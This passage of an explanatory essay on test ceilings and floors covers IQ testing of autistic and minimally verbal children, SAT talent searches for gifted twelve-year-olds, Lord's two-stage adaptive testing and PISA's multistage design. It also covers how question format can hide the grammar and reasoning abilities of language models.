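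IQs this low also depend on the choice of test. The 2021 guide mentions a study in which intellectually disabled adults took both tests. Every one had a higher IQ on the Wechsler, by 16.7 points on average.

### When there is nothing to rescore

Deviation scores can separate two children only if their raw scores differ. In the sample tested by Sansone and colleagues, 47% of people scored zero on the verbal reasoning subtest, compared with 0.3% on a non-verbal subtest of visual and spatial skills. People who scored zero on the verbal subtest may differ greatly in reasoning, but no formula can recover those differences from their scores. Sansone and colleagues recommend deviation scores only for people who understand the task well enough to score above zero.

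The Wechsler manuals don't allow an examiner to calculate an IQ if a child scores zero on too many subtests. *Intragenic DNA methylation in buccal epithelial cells and intellectual functioning* gives such children a default IQ of 40 in one of its analyses. This keeps them in the sample, but it records a low IQ for children whose IQ could not be measured.

Easier questions can separate children who found the first ones too hard, just as the harder questions on a university entrance test can separate able twelve-year-olds. Easier questions won't help a child who can't deal with the format, like the Polish girl with her maths test. *Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances* gives an extreme example: children with a hearing impairment score in the range for intellectual disability on the verbal part of the Wechsler but score average on Raven's Progressive Matrices, which needs no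 spoken instructions.

### Autistic children on two tests

Each question in Raven's matrices shows a set of geometric designs with one missing, and the test-taker chooses which of six or eight options completes the pattern. In *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence*, Dawson, Soulières and colleagues (2007) gave this test and the Wechsler to 38 autistic children. The children scored an average of 30 percentile points higher on the matrices than on the Wechsler, while non-autistic children showed no such gap.

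How many of the autistic children seemed disabled depended on the test. Bower reports in *Hidden Smarts* that about a third counted as "low functioning" by their Wechsler IQs, but only 5% did by their matrices scores. According to a textbook published by Macmillan, one child scored at the 24th percentile on one test and the 94th on the other.

Later studies found gaps of very different sizes. In a German sample of 48 autistic people, the gap was only 9 percentile points and appeared only among those with Wechsler IQs below 85. People picked for a low score on one test tend to do better on another by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because 15 psychiatric patients without autism who also had low IQs showed no gap. In another sample, autistic children who could speak did only moderately better on the matrices.

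Nader, Courchesne and colleagues (2014), in *Does WISC-IV Underestimate the Intelligence of Autistic Children?*, found an even larger gap than the original one. Their 25 autistic children scored at the 60th percentile on the matrices and the 21st on the fourth edition of the WISC, a difference of roughly 16 IQ points. This edition gives separate scores for four groups of skills, which show where the gap comes from.

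| Part of the WISC | Average score of the autistic children |
|---|---|
| Perceptual reasoning | 101.5 |
| Processing speed | 87.8 |
| Working memory | 87.0 |
| Verbal comprehension | 83.6 |

The perceptual reasoning score, which comes partly from puzzles like Raven's, did not differ significantly from the matrices score. The Wechsler had therefore measured the children's strength, but the overall IQ hid it by combining it with their weaker skills. All 25 children had completed the ten main subtests, so the problem was neither a floor effect nor a format they could not use.

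Dawson and colleagues concluded that researchers had underestimated the intelligence of autistic people. That conclusion depends on whether a score on Raven's matrices can represent intelligence as a whole. Psychologists value the test because people who score high on it usually score high on many other mental tests. The gap suggests that a high Raven's score is a less reliable sign of good verbal skills in autistic children, which weakens the case for using it as the only measure of their intelligence.

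*The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II* describes a tradition of dismissing autistic people's best results as isolated "islets of ability" that have little to do with real intelligence. This goes too far, because a child at the 94th percentile on a hard test of abstract reasoning can clearly reason about abstract patterns. But her score doesn't show whether she can follow a spoken lesson, remember a list of instructions or handle money. A teacher needs to know all of these things, and a single score, high or low, is a poor guide to them.

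Researchers also disagree about why the other scores are lower. The psychologist Uta Frith suggested to Bower that a lack of social insight makes it harder for autistic people to pick up knowledge and skills from others. If so, a low vocabulary score may accurately show which words a child knows but mislead about how well she could learn in a setting that suited her.

### Testing children who barely speak

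About 25% to 30% of autistic children are still minimally verbal after the age of five, according to *Exploring the clinical features of minimally verbal autistic children* (Guerrera, Fucà and colleagues, 2025). Courchesne, Meilleur and colleagues tested 30 such children aged 6 to 12 at two special schools in the Montreal area (*Autistic children at risk of being underestimated*, 2015). Twelve used no meaningful words, and the most talkative used fewer than five two-word phrases.

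The researchers gave the children only the WISC subtests that don't require a spoken answer. Even so, none of them could complete the test, and only six finished any subtest.

The same children also got a version of Raven's matrices in which each of the 36 puzzles is a board with a hole in it. The child fills the hole with one of six loose pieces, so she doesn't have to speak or even point, which many of the children couldn't do. If she stacked the pieces or tried them all in turn, the examiner removed a piece from an ordinary jigsaw and encouraged her to put it back. Then she had to choose the right piece from three. The examiner started the real test once she reliably put a single piece in the hole, even if it was the wrong one.

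The jigsaw worked as a positive control, and every child who needed the training managed its first step.

Of the 30 children, 26 completed the matrices. Seventeen scored at or above the 5th percentile, eight of them at or above the 50th, and three reached the 90th. Failing to complete the WISC had provided almost no evidence about how well these children could reason, because those who reasoned well had failed to complete it too.

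The lowest scores are harder to interpret. A child picking pieces at random would score 6 out of 36 on average, and 8 or more about a quarter of the time. The lowest score was 8, so the weakest children may have been guessing. Children who used no words averaged 12.75, well above chance, while those who used two-word phrases averaged 25. Either language and reasoning develop together in these children, or even this version of the test was easier for a child who understood some speech.

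The percentiles may also be too high. The 27 non-autistic children in the study had an average Wechsler IQ of 97, but their matrices scores were equivalent to an IQ of about 105. If the matrices norms overestimate everyone's IQ by 8 points, a child at the 5th percentile, with an estimated IQ of 75, would have an IQ of about 67. Some of the 17 children would then fall below the usual cut-off for intellectual disability of around 70. The eight at or above the 50th percentile would still be far above it.

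Courchesne and colleagues added two tasks on which autistic people had done unusually well in earlier studies. In one, the child had to find the match for a letter among up to 25 distracting letters. Nearly every child found the targets, so the number found hit a ceiling and only the times were informative. In the other, the child looked for a shape hidden in a larger picture. Children who did well on the matrices were also faster at the first task (a correlation of −0.67 between score and time) and found more hidden shapes (0.72). The matrices scores are therefore unlikely to have been mostly luck, but all three tasks rely on looking closely at patterns, so these correlations provide little evidence about the children's other abilities.

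Children can still score near the bottom of a test that doesn't require speech. Seven of the children had earlier taken the Leiter, an intelligence test designed for children with language difficulties. Their median score was at the 2nd percentile, compared with the 19th on the matrices. The two tests ranked the children in much the same order (a correlation of 0.82), so they seem to have measured similar abilities. The lower Leiter scores could reflect a less suitable format, stricter norms or the time between the tests.

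Four children got no score on the matrices test and nine scored below the 5th percentile. Courchesne and colleagues say these children may have very limited abilities, or the new tests may not have suited them either. Some had learned at school to stack objects of the same shape, which interferes with a task that requires choosing one piece. Strangers and a change of routine also distressed some children.

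A tester can deal with some of these obstacles without changing what the test measures. The 2021 guide by Hessl and colleagues recommends extra practice, simpler instructions and small rewards, but warns against help that does part of the task, such as directing a child's attention during a test of attention. Even a carefully adapted test has a lower limit. A team led by Hessl adapted seven cognitive tests and tried them on 242 people with intellectual disabilities. According to the National Fragile X Foundation, all seven gave accurate results for people with a mental age of five or more, but an 18-year-old man with fragile X syndrome and an IQ in the low 40s may have a mental age of three.

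## Able twelve-year-olds given a university entrance test

A twelve-year-old who gets full marks on her school's maths test may be one year or five years ahead of her class. Since the 1970s, American universities have run talent searches to measure how far ahead such children are. Children who do very well on a school test then take the SAT, a university entrance test written for 16- to 18-year-olds. Its maths and verbal parts are each scored from 200 to 800.

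When able twelve-year-olds take a university entrance test, psychologists call it above-level testing. Warne (2012), in *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted*, traces the practice to the earliest days of gifted education and finds that its users most often wanted a higher ceiling, more widely spread scores and better reliability.

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, turned above-level testing into a mass procedure. According to Nature (2016), the idea grew out of his meeting with Joseph Bates, a 12-year-old who was far ahead of his classmates in maths. Stanley gave him several tests, including the SAT, and later called him "student zero". In 1971 Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which held its first talent search in 1972. Stanley (1990) gave some of the credit for above-level testing to Leta Hollingworth,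 who had studied exceptionally gifted children half a century earlier.

### How a talent search works

The first screen is an ordinary achievement test that schools already give, such as the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills. Organisers invite children who score above a cut-off, usually between the 95th and 97th percentiles, to take the SAT in seventh or eighth grade. They take the same test as university applicants. *The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth* (Lubinski, 1994) reports that SMPY took the top 3%.

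*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports that more than 200,000 children a year were taking part by the mid-2000s. Those who matched the average score of university-bound final-year students could attend a summer programme, where they typically completed a full high-school course in three weeks.

The first screen only needs to be accurate near the cut-off. It does no harm if the top 1% of pupils all get full marks on it, because they will all take the SAT anyway. But if 6% got full marks, the organisers couldn't use the test to pick out the top 3%.

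### What the SAT revealed

Nearly all very able students score close to the maximum on the SAT when they take it at the usual age. If they take it before they turn 13, their scores spread out like those of ordinary university applicants, according to Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*. About one child in 10,000 scores 700 or more in maths at that age. An ordinary school test might not have distinguished such a child from one who scored 450.

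Matthew Makel, a researcher on Duke University's talent search, said that the SAT would not have distinguished the ablest children from many of their peers if they had taken it a year or two later. For a few children, it was already too easy at 12. Park describes 18 participants who later got tenure-track posts in science, technology, engineering or maths at leading universities. As children, they had averaged 697 in maths, and two had scored the maximum of 800.

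Benbow and Lubinski (1993), in *Psychological profiles of the mathematically talented*, point out that IQs in the top 1% run from about 135 to over 200, a range as wide as the one from 66 to 134. This range overstates how much the group varies. If IQs follow a bell curve, half of the top 1% are below 139. The top quarter of the group averages about 147 and the bottom quarter about 136, so the typical difference is closer to 11 points than to 65.

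### Do the differences matter later?

Many psychologists believed that beyond a certain level, extra ability made little difference to achievement. Benbow (1992), in *Academic Achievement in Mathematics and Science of Students*, tested this by following 1,996 students in the top 1% of mathematical ability from age 13 to 23. They came from the searches of 1972 to 1974. Benbow (1982) gives the original number as 2,188, so about 9% had dropped out.

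Benbow compared the top quarter of these students, ranked by their childhood SAT maths scores, with the bottom quarter. The top quarter did significantly better on 34 of 37 measures, including science degrees, honours and the academic level of their college. The differences averaged 0.64 standard deviations, which means that on a typical measure, a randomly chosen student from the top quarter would be ahead of one from the bottom quarter about two times in three.

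The largest differences, averaging 1.24 standard deviations, were in later standardised tests. These are the least surprising, because they show only that children who do well on one such test do well on others. The smaller differences in grades, courses and prizes are better evidence that the SAT had measured something useful outside standardised tests.

Park studied 2,409 SMPY participants at least 25 years after they took the SAT. Together they had earned 817 patents and published 93 books. The balance between participants' maths and verbal scores was a good predictor of whether they would produce patents or books, while their total score was a poor one.

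| Later achievement | Average maths score as a child | Average verbal score as a child |
|---|---|---|
| Held a patent | 626 | 471 |
| Published a literary work | 561 | 567 |

A school test with a low ceiling can also hide that a child is better at maths than at reading, because she may get full marks in both. The Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* (2018) recommends above-level tests to parents and teachers partly for that reason.

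### The top one in ten thousand

Two groups of researchers have followed children in the top 0.01%, who scored at least 700 in the maths part or 630 in the verbal part before they turned 13. Duke Today's *Researchers Confirm Link Between High Test Scores In Adolescence And Adult Accomplishments* describes 259 of them from Duke's talent search. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 7.5% were tenured professors and 9% held a patent. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) adds that 4.3% had tenure at research-intensive universities.

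Lubinski and colleagues had earlier followed 380 such children from SMPY and compared them with 586 people who had been graduate students in top-ranked American departments of maths, engineering and physical science. The table shows both groups alongside SMPY's top 1% and the general population, whose figures come from Lubinski and Benbow (2021).

| Group | Has a doctorate | Holds a patent |
|---|---|---|
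| General population | Under 2% | 1% |
| Top 1%, SMPY | 28% of men, 24% of women | 7% |
| Top 0.01%, Duke | 37% | 9% |
| Top 0.01%, SMPY | 52% | 15% |
| Former graduate students | 78% | 27% |

The groups differ in age and in how researchers counted their achievements, so small gaps between them mean little. The Duke team searched the web, while Lubinski and colleagues surveyed people directly. A web search can miss a degree that nobody has put online, which may be one reason the Duke figures are lower. The 7% figure for patents is also slightly too high for the top 1%, because the sample includes extra people from the top 0.01%.

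The comparison with the general population is the least informative one in the table. The gap is enormous, but most people never took part in anything like a talent search, and many couldn't have afforded a doctorate. The gap between the top 1% and the top 0.01% better shows what the SAT added, because all these children had done well at school. That gap is much smaller, and for patents in the Duke data it is only a couple of percentage points.

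Outcomes can have ceilings and floors too. Everyone with a doctorate counts the same, whether or not they went on to do important work, and everyone without a patent counts as zero, so these measures could hide some of the differences between the top 1% and the top 0.01%.

### Why a high score may not be the cause

All of these results are correlations. A child with a high SAT score may also have had parents who taught her algebra at home, paid for good schools and knew how to apply to a leading university. A twelve-year-old who has never seen an algebra problem and has to work out a method can get the same score as one who only has to remember the method her father taught her.

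A child who scored well could also take summer courses that lower-scoring children were not offered, and her parents and teachers knew she had done well. These advantages may explain some of the later achievements. Lubinski and Benbow cite a study that allowed for people's level of education and the quality of their university, and found similar differences between the top and bottom of the top 1%. This makes better universities a less likely explanation for the result, but it doesn't account for encouragement or summer courses.

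A researcher could estimate the effect of the summer programme by comparing children just above its cut-off with children just below it. The two groups would have almost the same ability, so a jump in achievement at the cut-off would suggest that the programme caused it.

Interests and circumstances matter too. In the study by Lubinski and colleagues, 20% of the men who had scored 700 or more in maths held a patent, compared with 9% of the women with such scores. Makel concludes that ability and commitment both affect what people achieve, provided they get the opportunity.

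Luck in the original test is a weaker objection than it may seem. Some children reached the top group by guessing well, which makes the group less able than its scores suggest and should weaken its link with later success.

### Choosing the second test by the first

A talent search has only one follow-up test, which is harder than the first. A tester who also has an easier test can use the same method with people who do badly on the first.

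Alfred Binet's intelligence test, published in Paris in 1905 and revised in 1908, led to an early method of matching questions to a child's ability. Its tasks came to be grouped by age. The examiner starts near the child's own age, moves down until the child passes every task at some level, and then moves up until she fails every task at another. He assumes she would pass everything below the first level and fail everything above the second. This saves a lot of time, but a child who loses interest for ten minutes may never reach questions she could have answered.

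Lord (1969), in *A Theoretical Study of Two-Stage Testing*, worked out the mathematics for two-stage written tests. Everyone first takes a short routing test, and their score determines which of several second tests they take.

Suppose pupils first answer 11 questions of difficulty 0, then 20 questions that are either all of difficulty −2 or all of difficulty 2. In the logistic model from the first section, the two second tests are equally informative about a pupil of ability 0, but the easy one is more informative about pupils below 0 and the hard one about pupils above 0. A pupil of ability 0 will get 5.5 of the first 11 right on average, so the tester should give the easy test to pupils who get 0 to 5 right and the hard test to those who get 6 or more.

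Ana gets 8 right on the first test and 10 on the hard one. Ben gets 5 right on the first and 16 on the easy one. Ben has 21 correct answers to Ana's 18, but his were to easier questions. To compare them, the tester converts each score into an ability:

ability = difficulty + log(number right / number wrong)

She then averages each pupil's two results, giving more weight to the more precise one.

| | Ability from first test | Ability from second test | Combined |
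|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| Ben | −0.18 | −0.61 | −0.42 |

Ana's ability is about two points higher than Ben's. She would have scored 19 or 20 out of 20 on his second test, and he would have scored about 2 on hers. The formula gives an infinite ability to anyone with a perfect score, so Lord subtracted half a mark from perfect scores.

### Putting two tests on one scale

This calculation works only if the tester knows that the hard test is 4 points harder than the easy one. She can't find that out by giving each test to a different class, because hard questions seem easier when a more able class answers them. The usual solution is to put some of the same questions in both tests.

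Suppose the shared questions are 1.5 points harder than the average question on the easy test and 2.5 points easier than the average question on the hard test. The hard test's average question must then be 4 points harder than the easy test's. The tester can add 4 to every difficulty on the hard test's own scale to make the abilities of pupils who took different tests comparable.

The method assumes that both tests measure the same ability. If the harder test also has longer instructions, a slow reader's ability will seem to drop when she moves up to it, even if both tests are scored on a common scale.

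### How much a second test gains

Lord had a computer calculate the precision of nearly 200 designs. One of the best began with an 11-question routing test, followed by one of four 49-question tests. People who scored 0 to 2 on the routing test took the easiest of the four, those who scored 3 to 5 the second easiest, those who scored 6 to 8 the second hardest, and those who scored 9 or more the hardest.

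We can use his formulas to compare the two-stage test with an ordinary test of 60 equally hard questions. For someone who would get only 7% of those questions right, the two-stage test gives 1.9 times as much information, so the ordinary test would need about 114 questions to match it. For someone who would get half of them right, the two-stage test gives about 9% less information, because the ordinary test is already at the right difficulty for them. The gain is nearly all at the extremes of ability, where ceiling and floor effects occur.

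None of the designs that looked promising to Lord in advance turned out particularly well, and he warned against "feet-on-the-desk" planning. A routing test that is too short sends people to the wrong second test, while one that is too long leaves too few questions for the second test.

Guessing makes the problem worse. When people could get a fifth of the answers right by guessing, no two-stage design Lord tried was as good across the whole range as the best methods that adapt after every question. Lord's remedy was to make the routing test somewhat easier than the group's average ability would suggest.

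A test that adapts after every question follows a right answer with a harder question and a wrong answer with an easier one. An early mistake matters less because later questions soon correct for it, but the tester has to prepare many more questions. For a 60-question test, Lord put the number at 1,830 in principle and perhaps 600 in practice, compared with just over 200 for his two-stage designs.

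Hendrickson (2025), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Multistage Testing*, presents multistage tests, which adapt after each set of questions, as a compromise between fixed tests and tests that adapt after every question. PISA adopted a multistage test for reading in 2018. Its reading questions come in sets about the same text, so changing the difficulty after each answer would be awkward.

Yamamoto, Shin and Khorramdel (2019), in *Introduction of multistage adaptive testing design in PISA 2018*, describe the procedure. Each student began with one of eight opening blocks, chosen at random, which contained 7 to 10 questions. The computer then chose an easier or harder block of 12 to 15 questions, based partly on the student's score and partly on chance, and repeated this to choose a third block. It used only the answers it could mark itself, because nobody could mark the written ones in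 time. Each student answered 33 to 40 questions from a pool of 245. Many sets of questions appeared in more than one block so that scores from all the routes could be put on the same scale.

PISA swapped the second and third stages for a quarter of the students. Otherwise the third-stage questions would always have come last, where slow students might not reach them, and PISA would have overestimated the questions' difficulty. The unpaid Americans who left the later questions blank show how large such an effect can be.

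In simulations, the new design made scores 4% to 5% more precise on average and up to 10% more precise for the weakest and strongest students. A similar test for adults had done better and was 15% to 47% more efficient than a fixed test. These gains are small compared with Lord's, perhaps because a real test has to cover many kinds of text and can't consist of questions that are all equally hard.

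Wu (2025), in *Influence of Intersectional Routing Modules between Dimensions on Measurement*, proposes choosing even the first set of questions for each student, based on their results in related subjects. In simulations, this improved precision when the subjects were moderately correlated.

### What the first screen gets wrong

In Lord's design, a pupil who scores below her ability on the first test still takes a second one, which partly corrects the error in her final score. In a talent search, her low first score keeps her from taking the second test, so nobody discovers the error.

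Suppose 10,000 children take a school test whose scores correlate at 0.80 with SAT scores. If all of them took the SAT, 100 would be in the top 1%. The table shows how many of those 100 the talent search would find with different cut-offs, if scores on both tests follow a bell curve.

| Cut-off on the school test | Children invited to take the SAT | Found, out of the 100 best on the SAT |
|---|---|---|
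| 97th percentile | 300 | 65 |
| 95th percentile | 500 | 77 |
| 90th percentile | 1,000 | 91 |

Even with such a high correlation, the strictest cut-off misses about a third of the children the search is meant to find. A lower cut-off finds most of them, but the organisers have to test more than three times as many children.

Children just above the cut-off also tend to do worse next time. Suppose two versions of the school test correlate at 0.90. A child who scores at the 97th percentile on one will, on average, score around the 95th on the other, and has about one chance in three of reaching the 97th again. This regression towards the mean happens because more children are below the cut-off than above it, so those who score near it include more who were lucky than unlucky. A school that retested only the children it had selected might conclude that its programme was making them worse.

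Selection also makes the first test look less useful than it is. Suppose school test scores correlate at 0.60 with some later achievement among all children. Among the top 3%, the correlation would be about 0.25, even though each extra point still predicts as much extra achievement as it does among all children. The correlation falls because the top children's scores are closer together, so other factors account for a larger share of the differences in what they achieve.

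Park mentions professors of engineering and physical science who say that SAT maths scores don't mean much, because all their applicants score in the top 700s. A harder test would reduce the ceiling effect, but it couldn't undo the effect of admitting only people who are good at maths. To learn how much mathematical ability matters, the professors would also need to know how weaker students would have done. Among SMPY's top 1%, Benbow and Lubinski still found average correlations of 0.40 for girls and 0.45 for boys between eighth-grade SAT maths scores and maths and science test results at the end of high school.

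### Who gets tested at all

Critics quoted by Nature worry that talent searches miss gifted children in poor and rural districts. In many schools a child is tested only if a teacher or parent suggests it.

Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied a large Florida school district that changed how it found children for its gifted programme. Entry required an IQ of at least 130, or 116 for children who were still learning English or whose families were poor enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. Until 2005, psychologists gave the IQ test mainly to children referred by parents or teachers. The district then began giving every second-grader a short non-verbal reasoning test in class. Children who scored at least 130, or 115 if they were in either disadvantaged group, could take the full IQ test. Parents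 and teachers could still refer other children.

The IQ thresholds stayed the same, but the share of third-graders in the gifted programme rose from 3.3% to 5.5%.

| Third-graders | In the gifted programme before | In the gifted programme after |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or still learning English | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| All others | 5.1% | 6.6% |

Some of the rise may have come from an existing trend. Card and Giuliano estimate the effect of the screening itself at about 1.5 percentage points, and comparable schools elsewhere in Florida showed almost no change. When the district ran short of money and stopped the screening, the share fell back to its old level.

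Before the change, 13 of the district's 140 larger primary schools had no third-graders identified as gifted. Afterwards, every one of them had at least one. The earlier figures did not show that those 13 schools had no gifted children, because the district had tested too few children there to know.

The disadvantaged children whom the screening added had about the same average IQ, 124.5, as those whom the old system would have found anyway. A fifth of the added children scored 130 or more, enough to qualify without the lower threshold.

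Card and Giuliano studied only one district, and their results may depend on its non-verbal test and lower threshold. A universal screen also misses some able children, since a child who does badly on the short test may never take the full one. The district sensibly kept the old route open for these children.

A school achievement test would have been a poor substitute for the non-verbal one. The disadvantaged children the screening added had an average IQ at about the 95th percentile nationally. On the state's reading and maths tests, they averaged 0.81 standard deviations above the district's average, which is only about the 79th percentile on a bell curve. A talent search with a cut-off at the 95th percentile of such a test would not have invited most of them to take the SAT.

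## Language models asked the same thing in two ways

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next token of real texts, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the true token more likely. A chatbot writes by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again.

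The model first computes a score for each token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(score of token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

If there were only two tokens, this would be the logistic curve from the first section, with the gap between their scores replacing the gap between ability and difficulty. The probability of a whole sentence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end.

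A researcher can test a model's grammar without asking it any questions. She takes two sentences that differ in one place, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. Suppose that after "Rachelle had bought that", the model gives "chair" a probability of 0.1% and "chairs" 0.001%. It favours the grammatical sentence by 100 to 1, even though it would rarely write either.

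She can also show the model both sentences, ask which is more grammatical, and have it answer 1 or 2. Besides knowing the grammar, the model then has to interpret the question, apply it to the two sentences and turn the result into a digit. Psychologists face a similar choice between asking a toddler where Maxi will look and recording where the toddler looks. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared the two methods for language models in 2023, using three wordings of the question in English and Chinese. They found that direct probabilities generally gave better results.

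### Thirteen small models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether extra demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to with younger children. They tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. In each of four domains, they compared a test with higher demands to one with lower demands.

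| Domain | Higher demands | Lower demands |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the missing digits in a grid | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick question | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer |
| Word prediction | Ask which word comes next, then read the probability of the right word | Read its probability straight after the passage |
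| Grammar | Ask which of two sentences is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

One grid has three rows: 593, 892, 197; 847, 143, 542; and 122, 527 and a gap. The middle digit stays the same within a row, and each row has the same first digits and the same last digits in a different order, so the missing number is 823. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though the tempting answer is $3.

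The models generally scored higher on the tests with lower demands, and the gap was generally smaller in larger models. The interaction between model size and test method was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning.

Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training. For both analogies and word prediction, it did well on the lower-demand test earlier than on the higher-demand one.

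The Pythia models were an exception, as their gap stayed about the same at every size in both reasoning domains. Hu and Frank speculate that this is because Pythia was trained on about a tenth as much text as the other models. In grammar, the gap was flat for both Pythia and OLMo, but these models scored close to chance at every size when asked a question. This floor effect leaves open whether larger models from the same families would have narrowed the gap.

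On the reflective reasoning questions, the larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer. The small models slightly favoured the correct answer over the tempting one, but gave much more probability to odd answers that were neither. A small model could therefore pass the lower-demand test on the price of the coat without being able to work it out.

### How much of the gap is hidden ability?

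Guessing alone can produce a gap that shrinks as models improve. Suppose each grid has eight listed answers. A model that understands nothing will choose correctly 12.5% of the time but write the right digits perhaps 1% of the time. A model that understands 80% of the grids and guesses the rest will score 82.5% by choosing and 80% by writing. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, the logit from the first section, which partly corrects for ceilings and floors. The gap still shrinks on that scale, from 2.6 for the first model to 0.2 for the second, although neither has any hidden ability.

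The grammar test avoids this problem, because chance is 50% with either method. It also shows how questioning a model can understate its knowledge. Suppose a model gives the answer "1" a probability of 80% when the first sentence is grammatical and 60% when the second is. It picks "1" both times. Hu and Frank showed every pair in both orders, so this model would score 50%, even though it gave "1" a higher probability when "1" was correct.

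Word prediction has no guessing problem either, but it may have a ceiling. Hu and Frank scored it by the logarithm of the right word's probability. Going from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to this score, while going from 50% to 100% adds only 0.7. A model that already predicts the right word well has little room to improve its score, so the gap between the two tests will tend to close as its answers to the question improve. The study is therefore better evidence that questions underestimate what models know than that they do so more for small models.

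The more demanding format is also not obvious in advance. Hu and Frank mention a 2024 study by Peter West and colleagues in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them. Some of the wrong options in that study were designed to be hard to reject.

### A dispute about grammar

The choice of method matters most when someone claims that models lack an ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a dispute that began when Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical. The models' accuracy was low, their answers to the same sentence varied, and they answered yes too often. Hu and colleagues then arranged the same sentences in pairs and compared the probabilities that models assigned to them. Models scored at or near the maximum on most constructions. The exception was centre embedding, as in "The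 mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away", and people were near chance on that too.

Dentella and her colleagues objected that the comparison with people was now unfair, because nobody can directly measure the probabilities a person assigns to sentences. They also argued that a sentence is either grammatical or not, whereas the new test only shows which of two sentences a model rates higher. Millière replies that comparing two sentences still shows which grammatical features a model is sensitive to, and that the size of the model's preference predicts human judgements.

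Both sides are partly right, because they are measuring different things. A model may use grammar correctly but be unable to judge it when asked, which matters if it is used to mark essays. Asking directly can also work. Another study asked GPT-3 to rate sentences on a five-point scale, and GPT-3's ratings of one English construction correlated very highly with those of adults.

The direct method works only when researchers can see a model's probabilities, so Hu and Frank could not test models that companies offer only through a restricted interface.

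### Other reasons a model may fail

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue that researchers readily look for hidden reasons behind a model's successes but seldom behind its failures. In one experiment they cite, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the sentences with no introduction. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had faced.

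The models may have learned something about nesting from the examples, as well as what the task was. But the people may have learned the same from their training, so the conclusion that people were better no longer stands.

A model can also fail because it has to answer immediately. It does a limited amount of computation per token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation before it answers, a bit like using pen and paper instead of doing mental arithmetic. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model did better on hard maths and science questions when it could write more of these steps.

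The steps can also be internal computations instead of words. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat a computation as many times as the user chooses before it produces a word. Millière and Rathkopf gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but with more it switched to "glow sticks".

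The third cause is interference inside the model. In 2022, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock face. The network first memorised its practice sums and then developed a general method, but it continued to do badly on new sums for a while because the memorised answers interfered. The researchers could find the general method inside the network while its scores were still poor, which is unusually good evidence of a hidden ability.

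Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that interference only shows that the ability is fragile. They reply that the working mechanism is separate from whatever is blocking it. This is fair for a network small enough to examine part by part, but it can't support a claim about a large model in which nobody has found the mechanism.

### Fair comparisons that still end in failure

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fair. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each.

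Some image-recognition networks label a pattern of black and white noise "crossword puzzle". They have to pick a label from a fixed list that doesn't include "noise", so the answer is less absurd than it looks. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

Other failures persist when the test is changed. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. In another study, nine image networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one was inside the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The tasks they learned are a positive control, because the pictures and format were similar. The failure is therefore good evidence of a real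 weakness in networks of that kind, though not in AI systems generally.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

The disagreement is partly about what "can" means. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under fair testing conditions". In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they wrote "ideal conditions". The new wording is better because ideal conditions might include a lucky match between the right answers and words the model often produces anyway.

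A definition of capability also has to deal with luck on individual questions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar questions, since a model can fail one question because of ambiguous wording or because the marking software misread its answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the probability of success within a fixed computing budget to exceed some threshold. The budget matters because a model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

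Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a fuller definition. Roughly, a model can do something if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". It counts as trying to add if addition is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that it has intentions. They suggest checking this by changing the question. The answer should change if 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not if "plus" replaces the symbol. A model told to always say 57 will get 23 + 34 right but fail this check.

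Harding and Sharadin would evaluate a model by asking it many questions under several sets of conditions and discarding the answers that fail the check, which the researcher must specify beforehand. They would say the model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under any one set of conditions.

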